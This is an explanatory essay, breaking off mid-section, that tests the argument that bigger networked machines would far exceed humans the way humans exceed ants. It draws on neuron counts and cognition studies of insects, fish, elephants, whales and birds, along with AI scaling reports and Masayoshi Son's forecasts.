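# Does greater size make a greater mind? The argument from ant brains to networked superintelligence

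## What is the argument, and what would it have to show?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. One common argument that such systems are possible starts from the premise that ant and human brains differ only in size, complexity and experience. Its other premises are that machines can have far more of each than any person has, and that engineers can link machines into networks. The conclusion is that a large enough network should be as far beyond humans in intelligence as humans are beyond ants.

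A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other neurons and fires a brief electrical pulse when enough signals arrive close together. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another, and much of an animal's learning consists of changes in the strength of its synapses. An ant has roughly 250,000 neurons, depending on the species. A human has about 86 billion, connected by roughly 150 trillion synapses.

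An artificial neural network follows this plan loosely. Simple units pass numbers to one another, and each connection has an adjustable number, called a parameter or weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the parameters store what the network has learned. Parameters are therefore closer to synapses than to neurons, which matters when people compare the "size" of a model with that of a brain. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system.

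### The premises

The argument is easier to test in numbered steps:

1. Ant brains and human brains consist of the same kind of parts.
2. Differences in size, complexity and experience explain the difference between what ants can do and what humans can do.
3. Machines can have far more size, complexity and experience than a human, and can also form networks.
4. Above the human level, more size, complexity and experience continue to bring more ability.
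5. So large networked machines would far exceed human cognition, perhaps exponentially.

The conclusion follows only if the key words keep the same meaning throughout the argument, and they tend not to. For animals, "size" means number of neurons or brain mass, while for machines it usually means parameters, chips or compute. The first premise covers only ants and humans, so extending it to machines also requires showing that the parts of an artificial network do a job comparable to that of neurons.

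Of the five steps, the easiest to defend is that ant and human brains have common parts. *Recording from an Identified Neuron Efficiently Reveals Hazard for Brain Function* describes using a single goldfish neuron to test chemicals for harm to the brain. It justifies drawing conclusions about people from a fish on the grounds that neurons across the animal kingdom appear to use basically the same principles to become electrically excitable, to pass signals across synapses and to adjust those synapses during learning. Biologists worked out the electrical pulse in squid, synaptic transmission in frogs and squid, and, in a sea slug, much of what changes during learning. But having common parts establishes little on its own. A pocket calculator and a supercomputer both run on transistors, and explaining the difference between them also requires describing how the transistors are arranged.

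The claim that size, complexity and experience explain the difference in ability requires much more evidence. Its defender needs measurements of ability across many species and has to show that the three quantities predict it. Even "size" is ambiguous. Teles, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons*, reared tilapia from one stock in more and less crowded tanks and counted the neurons of 80 of them. Fish that took twelve months to grow a brain of a given mass had more than twice as many neurons as siblings that reached the same brain mass in five. Among fish from the same tank, those with heavier brains did not generally have more neurons. Brain mass and neuron number can therefore vary separately within a single species, so the defender has to specify which one "bigger brains" refers to.

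"Complexity" is even harder to define. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* (Estienne, Simion and colleagues, 2024) compared wrasses, some of which crack shellfish open against rocks, with other bony fish. The wrasses had a relatively larger forebrain, but it did not hold a larger share of the brain's cells. The extra bulk came from thick bundles of fibres between the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, and a structure that mammals and birds lack. If that wiring helps to explain the tool use, as Estienne and colleagues suspect, then the kind of complexity that counts is a particular arrangement, which an engineer cannot simply increase. A defender of the argument could define "complexity" to include every difference in wiring. The second premise would then be nearly true by definition, but the third would lose its content, because nobody could say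 what it means for a machine to have "more" complexity. "Experience" is also ambiguous. It may mean what one animal meets in its lifetime, or everything that earlier generations have handed down to it.

Whether machines can have far more of the relevant resources than a human brain is largely an engineering question, and for compute the evidence that they can is good. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, puts the yearly growth from better hardware at about 1.5 times, from rising investment at about 2.5 times and from more efficient algorithms at about 3 times. Together these multiply to roughly a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. Ten more years at that rate would increase effective compute by a factor of ten billion. The trend may not last, but even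 if it ended much sooner, the resources of a single human brain would be a poor guide to what a machine could have.

### Beyond the largest known case

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that the relation continues above the human level. Even if ability does rise with neuron number from ants through fish and monkeys to people, estimating the ability of a machine far larger than a human brain means extrapolating beyond all the known cases. That is less reliable than estimating the ability of an animal of intermediate size, which has known cases on both sides. Similarly, a child's heights at four and twelve give a fair estimate of the height at eight but an absurd one of the height at forty.

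Many curves can fit the same data. One may rise steadily forever, another may flatten just past the last point, and a third may turn down, yet all three can be almost identical over the measured range. More data from within that range do little to separate them. A case from beyond it would help, as would an understanding of the mechanism good enough to explain why the curve should keep its shape. Elephants and some whales have more neurons than humans, so they offer a natural test. However, no animal tests the other leap in the argument, from living tissue to electronics.

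Data from artificial networks are a better basis for predicting larger artificial networks than data from ants. Genewein and colleagues write that the fitted formulas relating performance to compute are highly predictive over a limited range, but that simple versions sometimes break down. They also warn that superintelligence may be very different from what extrapolating from today's systems would suggest.

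The conclusion also needs a standard, because "far exceed human cognition" could mean almost anything. Genewein and colleagues use AGI, artificial general intelligence, for a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. They set a much higher bar for superintelligence, which should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. This test is demanding but sensible, because humans already network their brains, and a machine that outperforms one person may still not outperform a research field.

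### Masayoshi Son's goldfish

Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, a major backer of OpenAI, made a well-known statement of the argument in December 2025. He told the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, that a human brain differs from a goldfish's by a factor of 10,000, and that AI will be 10,000 times smarter than humans, so "we will become fish". SpaceDaily carried the remarks in an AFP report, *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025).

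Son had already used this number at a SoftBank shareholders' meeting in June 2024, where he predicted AI 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person alive (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*). *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (Robson, 2024) reports that he expected AGI to be perhaps ten times smarter than humans, and the much larger jump to come from different models communicating like neurons in a brain. This version of the argument therefore also involves a network, with whole models in place of single cells.

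In AFP's account, Son gave no unit for the goldfish ratio, but neurons are the natural candidate. A brain with one ten-thousandth of the human number would have 8.6 million. Teles and colleagues fitted a formula for tilapia in which the number of neurons is about 420,000 times the 1.53 power of body length in centimetres. By that formula, a fish with 8.6 million neurons is about seven centimetres long, a believable length for a goldfish in a bowl. The formula may not fit goldfish exactly, but the ratio's order of magnitude is plausible.

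It is also rather arbitrary, because Son's forecast for AI would presumably have been a different number if he had picked another fish. Teles and colleagues counted between 584,000 and 16.4 million neurons in tilapia, so the human brain has from about 5,000 to about 147,000 times as many neurons as fish of that one species. The smallest known adult vertebrate brain, according to *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, belongs to a tiny fish from Myanmar and has 650,000 neurons, which puts the human multiple at about 132,000. Estienne and colleagues counted all brain cells, not just neurons, and found 6.7 million in the medaka (a small laboratory fish), 101 million in trout and 185 million in one of the tool-using wrasses.

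The larger problem is the step from "10,000 times as many neurons" to "10,000 times smarter". Neurons can be counted, but "times smarter" needs a scale of smartness with a zero and equal units, and it is far from obvious what such a scale could be. By the same arithmetic, a seven-centimetre fish should be some 34 times smarter than an ant, and it is hard to think of an observation that would confirm or refute this. Son also applies the ratio between humans and fish to AI and humans, but that ratio gives no reason why the two gaps should be the same size.

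### A more careful version

A stronger case drops the fish and the ant and begins with what computers can do that brains cannot. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow with more compute or better hardware:

- Input and output can be much faster, and present language models already take in several books within seconds.
- Internal processing can speed up, either because each step runs faster or because many lines of reasoning run in parallel.
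- Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and today's models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- A system does not depend on one physical machine, so it can move to a better computer, perhaps even while running, or spread over several.
- Operators can copy a system exactly, including the memory state that records its experience, and can then back up, pause or multiply the copies at will.
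- Copies can share what they have learned at high bandwidth, by replaying one another's recorded experience or, when they are alike, by pooling the learning signal itself, a possibility that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has often stressed.

These are all facts about computers, or modest projections from them, rather than inferences from animal brains, so a person can accept the whole list while doubting everything the argument says about ants. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if we count collectives of AI systems and not only single ones.

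Genewein and colleagues have some reservations. Analog computation, the kind brains do, could in principle use less energy. A system may not learn enough from recordings of someone else's decisions to make good decisions itself. They also cite Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, who argues that the narrowness of human communication is partly a strength because it forces people to build deep models of the world and of each other, and that a machine with ample bandwidth might never need to. Training on human text seems to give AI systems at least some of these abstractions anyway, though Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it gives them enough.

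The list also leaves open what kind of superiority these advantages would produce. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. In Bostrom's example, one running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Its advantage would be like that of humans over chimpanzees or elephants, which is not just a matter of speed or numbers.

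The original argument starts from a difference in quality between ant and human minds, but extra hardware most directly provides speed and numbers. An ant sped up a million times would still do only what ants do. Together, 344,000 ants have as many neurons as a person, yet no colony has proved a theorem. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that running more instances of the same AI system does not make the individual model more intelligent, although a large organisation of instances might be much more capable than any one of them. The defender therefore has to show either that larger networks individually think better, or that organising many ordinary minds in the right way improves the quality of their collective thinking.

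### The argument from self-improvement

People often confuse the argument from size with a different one, in which AI becomes superintelligent by improving itself. Son has used both. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 he described one model designing the next until the result is "exponentially smarter than all of us". This second argument relies on feedback, not on goldfish or neuron counts. If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting better AI can speed it up further, and growth may accelerate as long as each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find.

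Genewein and colleagues treat scaling, collectives of agents and recursive improvement as separate pathways, though progress on one may help the others. The arguments for these pathways can also fail separately. A self-improving system might get better by finding better algorithms while its hardware stayed the same, so that size had little to do with its progress. Conversely, bigger machines might keep getting smarter while human engineers did all the designing. Evidence about brains bears on the argument from size, while the argument from self-improvement depends on how much AI contributes to research and how quickly further discoveries become harder to make.

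## How much of the difference between an ant and a human is brain size?

An ant has roughly a millionth as many neurons as a human. *Ant brains* (Godfrey and Gronenberg) puts the number of cells in an ant's brain at about 50,000 to 150,000, depending on species and body size, which is below the commonly quoted figure of 250,000 neurons. *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021) reports Gronenberg's estimate of about 90,000 cells for a desert harvester ant species common in Arizona. A honeybee worker has about 810,000 neurons, according to *Arthropod spatial cognition* (Pfeffer and Wolf, 2020). A human has 86 billion neurons, about 106,000 times as many as the bee and about 960,000 times the number of cells in the harvester ant's brain.

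### How to count neurons

Biologists used to count brain cells slice by slice under a microscope, which was so tedious that they did it for only a few insects and no ants. In a newer method, researchers grind the brain in a detergent that breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. They stain the nuclei with a fluorescent dye, spread them evenly through a known volume of liquid, count those in a small sample and scale up. If a thousandth of the liquid contains 90 nuclei, the brain had about 90,000 cells. *All brains are made of this* relies on counts made this way for 27 mammal species, including humans, and notes that the method gives results similar to counts from slices.

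Some of the nuclei belong to supporting cells. *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) used an antibody that marks only neurons, and found that they make up about 89% of the brain cells in fruit flies and mosquitoes. If ants are similar, the harvester ant has about 80,000 neurons, and a human has just over a million times as many. The paper also reported about 199,000 neurons in the fruit fly, twice the usual figure of 100,000. An error of that size could reverse a comparison between an ant and a fly, but it hardly matters when comparing an ant with a human.

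| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Human multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy wasp | under 10,000 | over 8.6 million | Stolte |
| Desert harvester ant | 90,000 (all brain cells) | 960,000 | Stolte |
| Fruit fly | 199,000 | 430,000 | Raji and Potter |
| Housefly | 340,000 | 250,000 | Pfeffer and Wolf |
| Honeybee worker | 810,000 | 106,000 | Pfeffer and Wolf |
| Honeybee drone | 1.15 million | 75,000 | Pfeffer and Wolf |
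| Cockroach | 1.2 million | 72,000 | Pfeffer and Wolf |

Grinding up a brain destroys its wiring, so these counts give the number of parts and nothing about how they connect.

### What insects can learn

Bumblebees do not normally pull strings to get food, so string pulling is a fair test of whether an insect can learn something new to it. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* (2016), Alem, Perry and colleagues put artificial blue flowers containing sugar water under a low transparent table, each with a string attached. None of 291 untrained bees got the sugar in a first five-minute attempt, and most tried to reach it through the tabletop. The experimenters then taught 23 of 40 bees to pull the string by moving the flowers further under the table in stages. Training took an average of about five hours per bee.

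After watching a trained bee pull the string ten times, 15 of 25 other bees did it at their next attempt. Alem and colleagues then put one trained bee into each of three colonies and let the foragers out in pairs. After 150 outings per colony, 54 of the 104 foragers could pull strings, compared with none in three colonies without a trained bee. In one colony, the skill kept spreading after the trained bee died.

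A further test suggests that the bees did not understand what the string was for. When the experimenters coiled the string, so that the first tugs did not bring the flower any closer, all 27 observers failed. Alem and colleagues conclude that watching drew the bees to the right spot and, to a lesser extent, to the string itself. Each bee then worked out the pulling by trial and error, encouraged by the sight of the flower moving closer. Most animals that solve string puzzles appear to rely on the same feedback, although long-tailed macaques and wolves have succeeded with a coiled string.

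Bumblebees can also learn to roll a ball for a reward. *The frontiers of insect cognition* (Perry, Barron and Chittka, 2017) considers this harder to explain by simple association, because observers improved on the demonstrator's method without prompting. However, *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) points out that some bees rolled balls with no demonstrator, so individual exploration may account for part of the improvement.

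Bridges and colleagues wanted a task that no bee would solve alone. They built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and uncover the sugar. Three colonies without demonstrators had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. An earlier box had needed only one push, and 13 bees in two colonies had opened it within 12 days, also without a demonstrator. Demonstrators were difficult to train on the new box because bees would not touch the blue tab until the experimenters put sugar under it, and this sugar then had to be gradually withdrawn. Training took about two days per bee.

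Fifteen untrained bees each foraged alongside a trained one for 30 to 40 sessions, and five learned to open the box without ever receiving a reward for the first step. Bridges and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that a non-human animal can learn from others something it could not have discovered alone.

They also offer a simpler explanation. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, while others squeezed between them in one continuous movement, which almost merged the two steps into one. An observer following closely behind a squeezing bee made much the same movement and collected the sugar soon afterwards. Five of the ten observers with a squeezing demonstrator succeeded, and none of the five with the other kind did. The sample is small, though. If the demonstrator's technique had made no difference, all five successes would still have fallen in the squeezing group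 about one time in twelve.

Desert ants show what an even smaller brain can do outdoors. Species that search for dead insects far from the nest can return by path integration, keeping a running total of the direction and distance of each stretch they walk. An ant that has gone 30 metres north and then 40 metres east is 50 metres from home, and the total gives it the direction straight back. This requires only a way of sensing direction and distance and a memory that the ant can update, not a map. Ants also use landmarks. Pfeffer and Wolf describe an experiment by Bühlmann and colleagues that gave two desert species the same tests, with landmarks on some stretches and not on others. The North African species, which lives on bare salt pans, relied more on path integration, and the Australian one, which lives among grass tussocks, relied more on landmarks.

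Pfeffer and Wolf write that biologists can often trace such abilities to basic neural mechanisms. Perry and colleagues likewise cite a much simplified model of one insect brain region, the mushroom body, that could store a very large number of views and navigate between them. Researchers still disagree about whether any insect, even the honeybee, also has something like a map in its head.

Insects can also deal with small numbers, and this too may not require much brain. Perry and colleagues describe bumblebees that had to tell perches with sugar from perches with bitter quinine. The bees could recognise a plain diagonal bar flashed for 25 milliseconds, but to tell a circle from a spider shape they needed the picture to stay on display, apparently because they had to scan it bit by bit. An animal that scans items one at a time could count them with a signal for "another one" and a memory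 that moves up a step at each signal. *Bigger not necessarily better, when it comes to brains* (2009), a press release from Queen Mary, University of London, reports that in computer models a few hundred nerve cells could be enough to count. Such models show that a small circuit could do this, but not that bees have that circuit.

Honeybees even behave as if they know when they are unsure. In another experiment that Perry and colleagues review, bees could choose between two visual patterns, with sugar for a right answer and quinine for a wrong one, or leave without choosing. They left more often when the patterns were hard to tell apart, and did better on the hard trials when they could leave. Researchers have taken similar behaviour in vertebrates as a sign that the animal monitors its own certainty, but simpler learned associations could also explain it. Perry and colleagues leave the question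 open for both bees and vertebrates.

The simpler explanations do not mean that these animals are stupid. If a bee can solve a problem with a simple method, the problem did not require a large brain, even if it seemed to at first.

### What is a large brain for?

Chittka and Niven made the best-known case against equating brain size with intelligence in *Are bigger brains better?* (2009). They argue that much of the extra tissue in a large brain runs a larger body or repeats circuits that a small brain already has, and that neither is likely to produce the leaps in behaviour people associate with big brains.

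Larger bodies need larger brains partly for physical reasons. Larger animals need larger neurons, for example to carry signals over longer distances, and they need more of them. Pfeffer and Wolf explain that sensory cells and muscle cells vary in diameter by no more than about a factor of ten across the animal kingdom. A bigger eye or muscle therefore contains many more cells, and the brain needs more neurons to handle them.

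One could in principle subtract the neurons that run the body and compare what remains, but a rough calculation suggests that this would be unreliable for ants and humans. Godfrey and Gronenberg give about 50,000 brain cells for an ant that weighs 1.3 milligrams. A 70-kilogram person weighs 54 million times as much and has about 86 billion neurons, 1.7 million times as many. If the neurons needed to run a body increased with the two-thirds power of its weight, as surface area does, the person's larger body would account for a factor of about 140,000, leaving a factor of 12 unexplained. If the power were three-quarters, the unexplained factor would be less than three. Neither result is very reliable, because other mammals that weigh as much as a human run their bodies with far fewer neurons. Pfeffer and Wolf themselves call it speculative to treat the remainder as a measure of cognitive performance.

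Repeated circuits are the other large use of a bigger brain's extra neurons. According to Stolte, a small insect may have one or a few neurons for a particular function where a vertebrate has thousands or tens of thousands. Chittka and Niven accept that this repetition allows more precise senses, more parallel processing and more storage. In Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*, Chittka compared many bigger brains to bigger hard drives.

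A new ability may also need very few new neurons. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* (Lihoreau, Latty and Chittka, 2012) discusses paper wasps that recognise one another by their facial markings. Researchers found no discernible difference in size between the visual regions of these wasps' brains and those of close relatives that do not learn faces. In artificial networks, a few hundred neurons are enough for basic face recognition.

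Another of their examples is the honeybee's waggle dance. A returning forager runs across the comb, signalling the direction of food by the angle of the run and the distance by its duration. The dance draws on at least five senses. Anatomists have searched the brains of worker honeybees for pathways that queens, drones and workers of non-dancing species lack, and found none. Lihoreau and colleagues suggest that a few new connections between existing circuits may have been enough to produce the dance.

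This evidence is suggestive, but anatomists could easily have missed a small addition. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, warn that their counts would probably not detect small changes within parts of the central brain, even if those changes affected behaviour. The failure to find a dance circuit is therefore as consistent with a change of a few hundred neurons as with a change in wiring alone. Neither possibility fits the idea that a major new behaviour needs a much bigger brain.

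### More neurons, but not more ability

Insects with more neurons are often not the more capable ones, which suggests that neuron number does not largely determine intelligence. A cockroach has about one and a half times as many neurons as a worker honeybee, but it has nothing like the honeybee's waggle dance. Fruit flies have more neurons than ants. Godfrey and Gronenberg think the main reason is that worker ants do not fly, and so need little fast visual processing. The visual centres take up almost half of a fly's brain but only about 2% of a typical worker ant's.

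Among honeybees, drones have about 40% more neurons than workers, but the workers do the foraging, dancing and comb building. Most of the drones' extra cells are in the optic lobes, which process vision. Barrett and Godfrey found a similar pattern in males of a solitary desert bee. Large males had about 980,000 brain cells and small males about 800,000, and the whole difference was in the optic lobes. The females averaged 1.44 million cells, well above a honeybee worker's total, although they live alone and do not dance.

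The fairy wasp is at the bottom of the range, with a body about as long as three human hairs are wide. It has fewer than 10,000 neurons, yet it can walk, fly, mate, find a host insect and lay its eggs there. *Extremely small wasps independently lost the nuclei in the brain neurons* describes two species of about this size whose brains have only about 600 nuclei, because most of their neurons have lost theirs. These wasps have far more neurons than nuclei, so it would be wrong to say that they fly with 600 neurons.

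These comparisons show that neuron number is a poor guide to ability when the numbers differ by a factor of two or even ten, but they do not show that a factor of a million makes no difference. Similarly, a person's height is a poor predictor of whether they will win a particular basketball game, even though a team of adults will beat a team of toddlers.

### Evidence that size matters

Neurons use a lot of energy, and Godfrey and Gronenberg argue that animals will therefore not have more of them than they need to survive in their environment. If so, large brains must do something useful enough to justify the energy they use, though this could be sharper vision as easily as better reasoning.

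More direct evidence comes from Collado, Montaner and colleagues (2021), in *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees*. They caught 120 wild bees of 16 species in southern Spain and offered each one a yellow and a blue strip of card, one dipped in sugar water and the other in plain water. After seven rounds of training, they dipped both strips in plain water and recorded which one the bee tried first. On average, the probability that a bee chose the colour that had carried sugar was 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Species with heavier brains were more likely to choose correctly, and they also got faster at finding the right strip during training.

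Absolute brain weight had a clear effect on success in the final test, estimated at 3.18 with an interval from 0.82 to 6.19. (The units come from a statistical model, so what matters is whether the interval excludes zero.) For brain weight relative to body size, the interval ran from −0.80 to 9.87. Collado and colleagues report an advantage for both measures, but the second result is also compatible with no effect, so some of the apparent advantage of bigger brains may come from bigger bodies. They also had to leave out another 45 bees, from three groups that ignored the task or did not react to it. One of those groups was the carpenter bees, which include some of the largest bees, and their results could have changed the trend in either direction.

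Perry and colleagues are sceptical of this kind of evidence because brains and abilities can each be measured in many ways, so a researcher who tries enough combinations will almost certainly find a correlation. They write that "the task that requires a large brain remains to be discovered". This challenge is fair but hard to meet, because showing that a task needs a large brain would mean ruling out every possible small circuit, including those nobody has thought of.

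The bumblebees that could not recognise a briefly flashed shape also raise a difficulty for Chittka and Niven. Perry and colleagues contrast them with primates, which can pick out important details at a glance by processing many parts of a scene in parallel. On this account, copying the same visual circuit many times sharpens the picture and also adds a new ability, because it lets an animal recognise something visible only for an instant, which a scanning animal cannot do.

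A whole mind also requires more neurons than a single task does. A few hundred may be enough for counting, and a few hundred more for recognising faces. A person has to do these things and thousands of others, remember decades of events, and use what they learned in one area to solve a problem in another. The small models do not show how many neurons all of this would take.

### What no insect does

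Bees are clever, but the gap between them and humans is still large. The waggle dance is a real symbolic code, but as Perry and colleagues note, it conveys predictable information about locations and bees cannot use it for anything else. A honeybee can indicate where some flowers are, but it cannot add that they were better last year, ask whether another bee has been there, or describe a place that does not exist. People can do all of this because they combine a limited stock of words into an unlimited number of sentences, including sentences about other sentences.

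Insects and humans differ just as much in planning. When bees had no demonstrator, Bridges and colleagues could not train them to push a single unrewarded tab without first putting sugar under it, although the real reward was only one more push away. People spend ten years training for a profession, or plant trees that will not bear fruit until they are old. The closest insect example in Perry and colleagues' review is probably a group of parasitic wasps that look after several hidden nests at once and remember how well and how recently they stocked each one. Their memory is impressive, but they use it to carry out a routine that every female of the species follows.

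Humans also build explicit theories. A desert ant's brain in effect adds up vectors, but the ant cannot state the rule, check whether it is correct or use it to design a bridge. A person who has learned the rule can do all three, and can teach it to someone who has never seen a desert. Much of this depends on knowledge that people inherit from one another, so the individual brain does not explain all of it. But teaching has never given an ant or a bee anything comparable.

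### What size explains

The difference between an ant and a human can't be divided into a percentage due to brain size and a percentage due to wiring, because neurons do nothing useful without the right connections, and connections can't exist without neurons. A single comparison between ants and humans also can't isolate the effect of size, because the two lineages split more than half a billion years ago and their brains now differ in layout as well as in number of neurons.

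Size very probably explains why an ant could not have a human mind. It is hard to believe that 90,000 neurons could hold an adult human's skills, lifetime of memories and vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, and Chittka and Niven accept that larger brains have the benefit of more storage. However, size does not explain why humans have language and theories at all. The cockroach and the drone have extra neurons but show no extra intelligence, while the honeybee's dance seems to have needed few or no new neurons. The premise that size, complexity and experience together account for the difference may still be true, but much of the difference must then come from wiring, which the premise includes under "complexity".

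Godfrey and Gronenberg end their article with a joke about an ant brain enlarged to the weight of a human one. Because ants pack their brain cells more tightly than humans do, it would have more than 500 billion cells, and its owner would "probably speak more than 10 languages fluently". If the enlarged brain only repeated the circuits of an ordinary ant, the ant might have an extraordinary sense of smell and remember every route it had ever walked. To speak even one language, it would need circuits that no ant has, and we cannot infer from the number of cells whether it would have them.

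## Why do larger brains than ours not belong to cleverer animals?

The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, an African elephant's about 4.6 and a sperm whale's almost 8. If brain size determined intelligence, humans would be much less intelligent than both animals. Elephants and whales are clever, but nobody has found one that can match an adult human at language or abstract reasoning.

Biologists long dealt with this problem by correcting for body size. The encephalization quotient divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its body weight. Humans score 7 to 8, whales and dolphins around 3, and African elephants 1.3. This puts humans at the top, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, point out that it also puts elephants level with squirrels and camels, and capuchin monkeys above the great apes. Neither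 result fits how these animals behave. Willemet (2013), in *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals*, argues that no single formula can predict a mammal's brain mass from its body size, because brain size rises with body size at different rates in different groups of mammals.

### The elephant's 257 billion neurons

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the cells in the brain of one adult male African elephant with the same grinding-and-staining method used on insect brains. They found 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex, the outer layer of the forebrain that is central to flexible behaviour, weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about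 16.3 billion in a human cortex.

The elephant's cortical neurons are large and far apart. A milligram of its cortical grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies, has about 3,700 neurons, compared with about 21,000 in humans and 122,000 in mice. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which covers 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals, found that neuron density falls as brains get larger. Primates partly avoid this decline because most of their cortical neurons stay small as the brain grows. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling the mass of a rodent's brain adds only about 60% more neurons, while an owl monkey has twice the brain mass of a marmoset and roughly twice the neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

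Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex probably sets humans apart. This is plausible, but the elephant is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the team narrowed their hypothesis to the cortex after the elephant count refuted an earlier version. They had proposed that cognitive ability correlated best with the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. By that measure the elephant has 256 billion and a human about 85 billion, so the elephant should be cleverer.

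They did so because most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, whereas this elephant had 45. If thinking requires only four to one, some 227 billion of the elephant's neurons are surplus, and they may help control the trunk or process the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. But Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had not traced where those neurons connect. They also counted only one animal, but this matters less because the cortical count would have to be wrong by a factor of three to change the comparison with humans.

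### The disputed whale counts

The hypothesis took its present form partly to accommodate the elephant, so it needs testing on other large brains. For a decade, whales seemed to refute it. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They cut one hemisphere of each brain into slabs, took small samples at regular intervals, counted the neurons inside tiny frames under a microscope, and scaled the counts up by volume. The neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, averaged 37.2 billion neurons, nearly twice as many as the same technique finds in humans. The lowest of the ten counts was 29.1 billion. Mortensen and colleagues concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain why humans are cognitively superior to whales.

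Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues challenged such figures in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (September 2025). Earlier researchers had used the microscope technique to estimate that this species has 12.8 billion cortical neurons. Avelino-de-Souza's team, which includes Herculano-Houzel, broke up an entire hemisphere, counted nuclei, and estimated 3.2 billion for the whole cortex. They attribute the difference to sparse sampling, since the earlier researchers had looked at 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

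The same criticism applies to the pilot whales. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per animal, so each counted neuron represented almost 190 million others. Still, the small sample size does not seem enough to explain the gap. Counting 198 randomly chosen cells gives a random error of about 7%. Uneven density across the cortex would increase this, but such errors should make some totals too low and others too high, not make all ten far too high. If the pilot whale figure is wrong, there was probably also a systematic problem, for example in how the researchers chose sampling sites or identified cells.

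An earlier prediction supports the lower figures. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* studied hoofed mammals, whales' closest living relatives on land, and suggested that whales would have similarly sparse cortices. The formula for this group gives about 3.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of 3.6 kilograms, the average in Mortensen and colleagues' sample. That is less than a tenth of the number they reported. But Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues studied only one minke whale and no pilot whales. They preserved the other half of its brain for microscope work, so researchers could try both methods on the same animal.

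| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion (earlier count: 12.8 billion) |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 g | 37.2 billion (disputed) |

If the new whale count is right, the minke whale has about as many cortical neurons as a baboon, and the most serious counterexample to the hypothesis fails.

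Whale brains may also be large for reasons largely unrelated to thinking. One theory is that they evolved partly to cope with cold, since an animal loses heat perhaps 90 times faster in water than in air of the same temperature. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note that all the cortical neurons of minke whales contain a protein associated with heat production, compared with about 35% of those in hoofed mammals. Neurons that spend much of their energy on heat may be worse at processing signals, in which case a whale neuron and a monkey neuron should not count equally.

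### Small brains with many neurons

Some birds have tiny brains but many neurons. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrot and songbird brains contain on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots have an unusually large share of these neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex, so a large parrot or crow can have as many forebrain neurons as a monkey with a much bigger brain. *Bird brains*, a commentary on these counts, adds that small, tightly packed neurons may communicate faster.

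Researchers have given the cylinder task to both birds and apes. An animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube, and then faces a transparent one. To succeed, it has to go round to the opening instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, ravens succeeded every time, as chimpanzees do, though chimpanzees' brains are about 26 times larger. Jackdaws did better than bonobos and gorillas, whose brains are 70 to 94 times larger.

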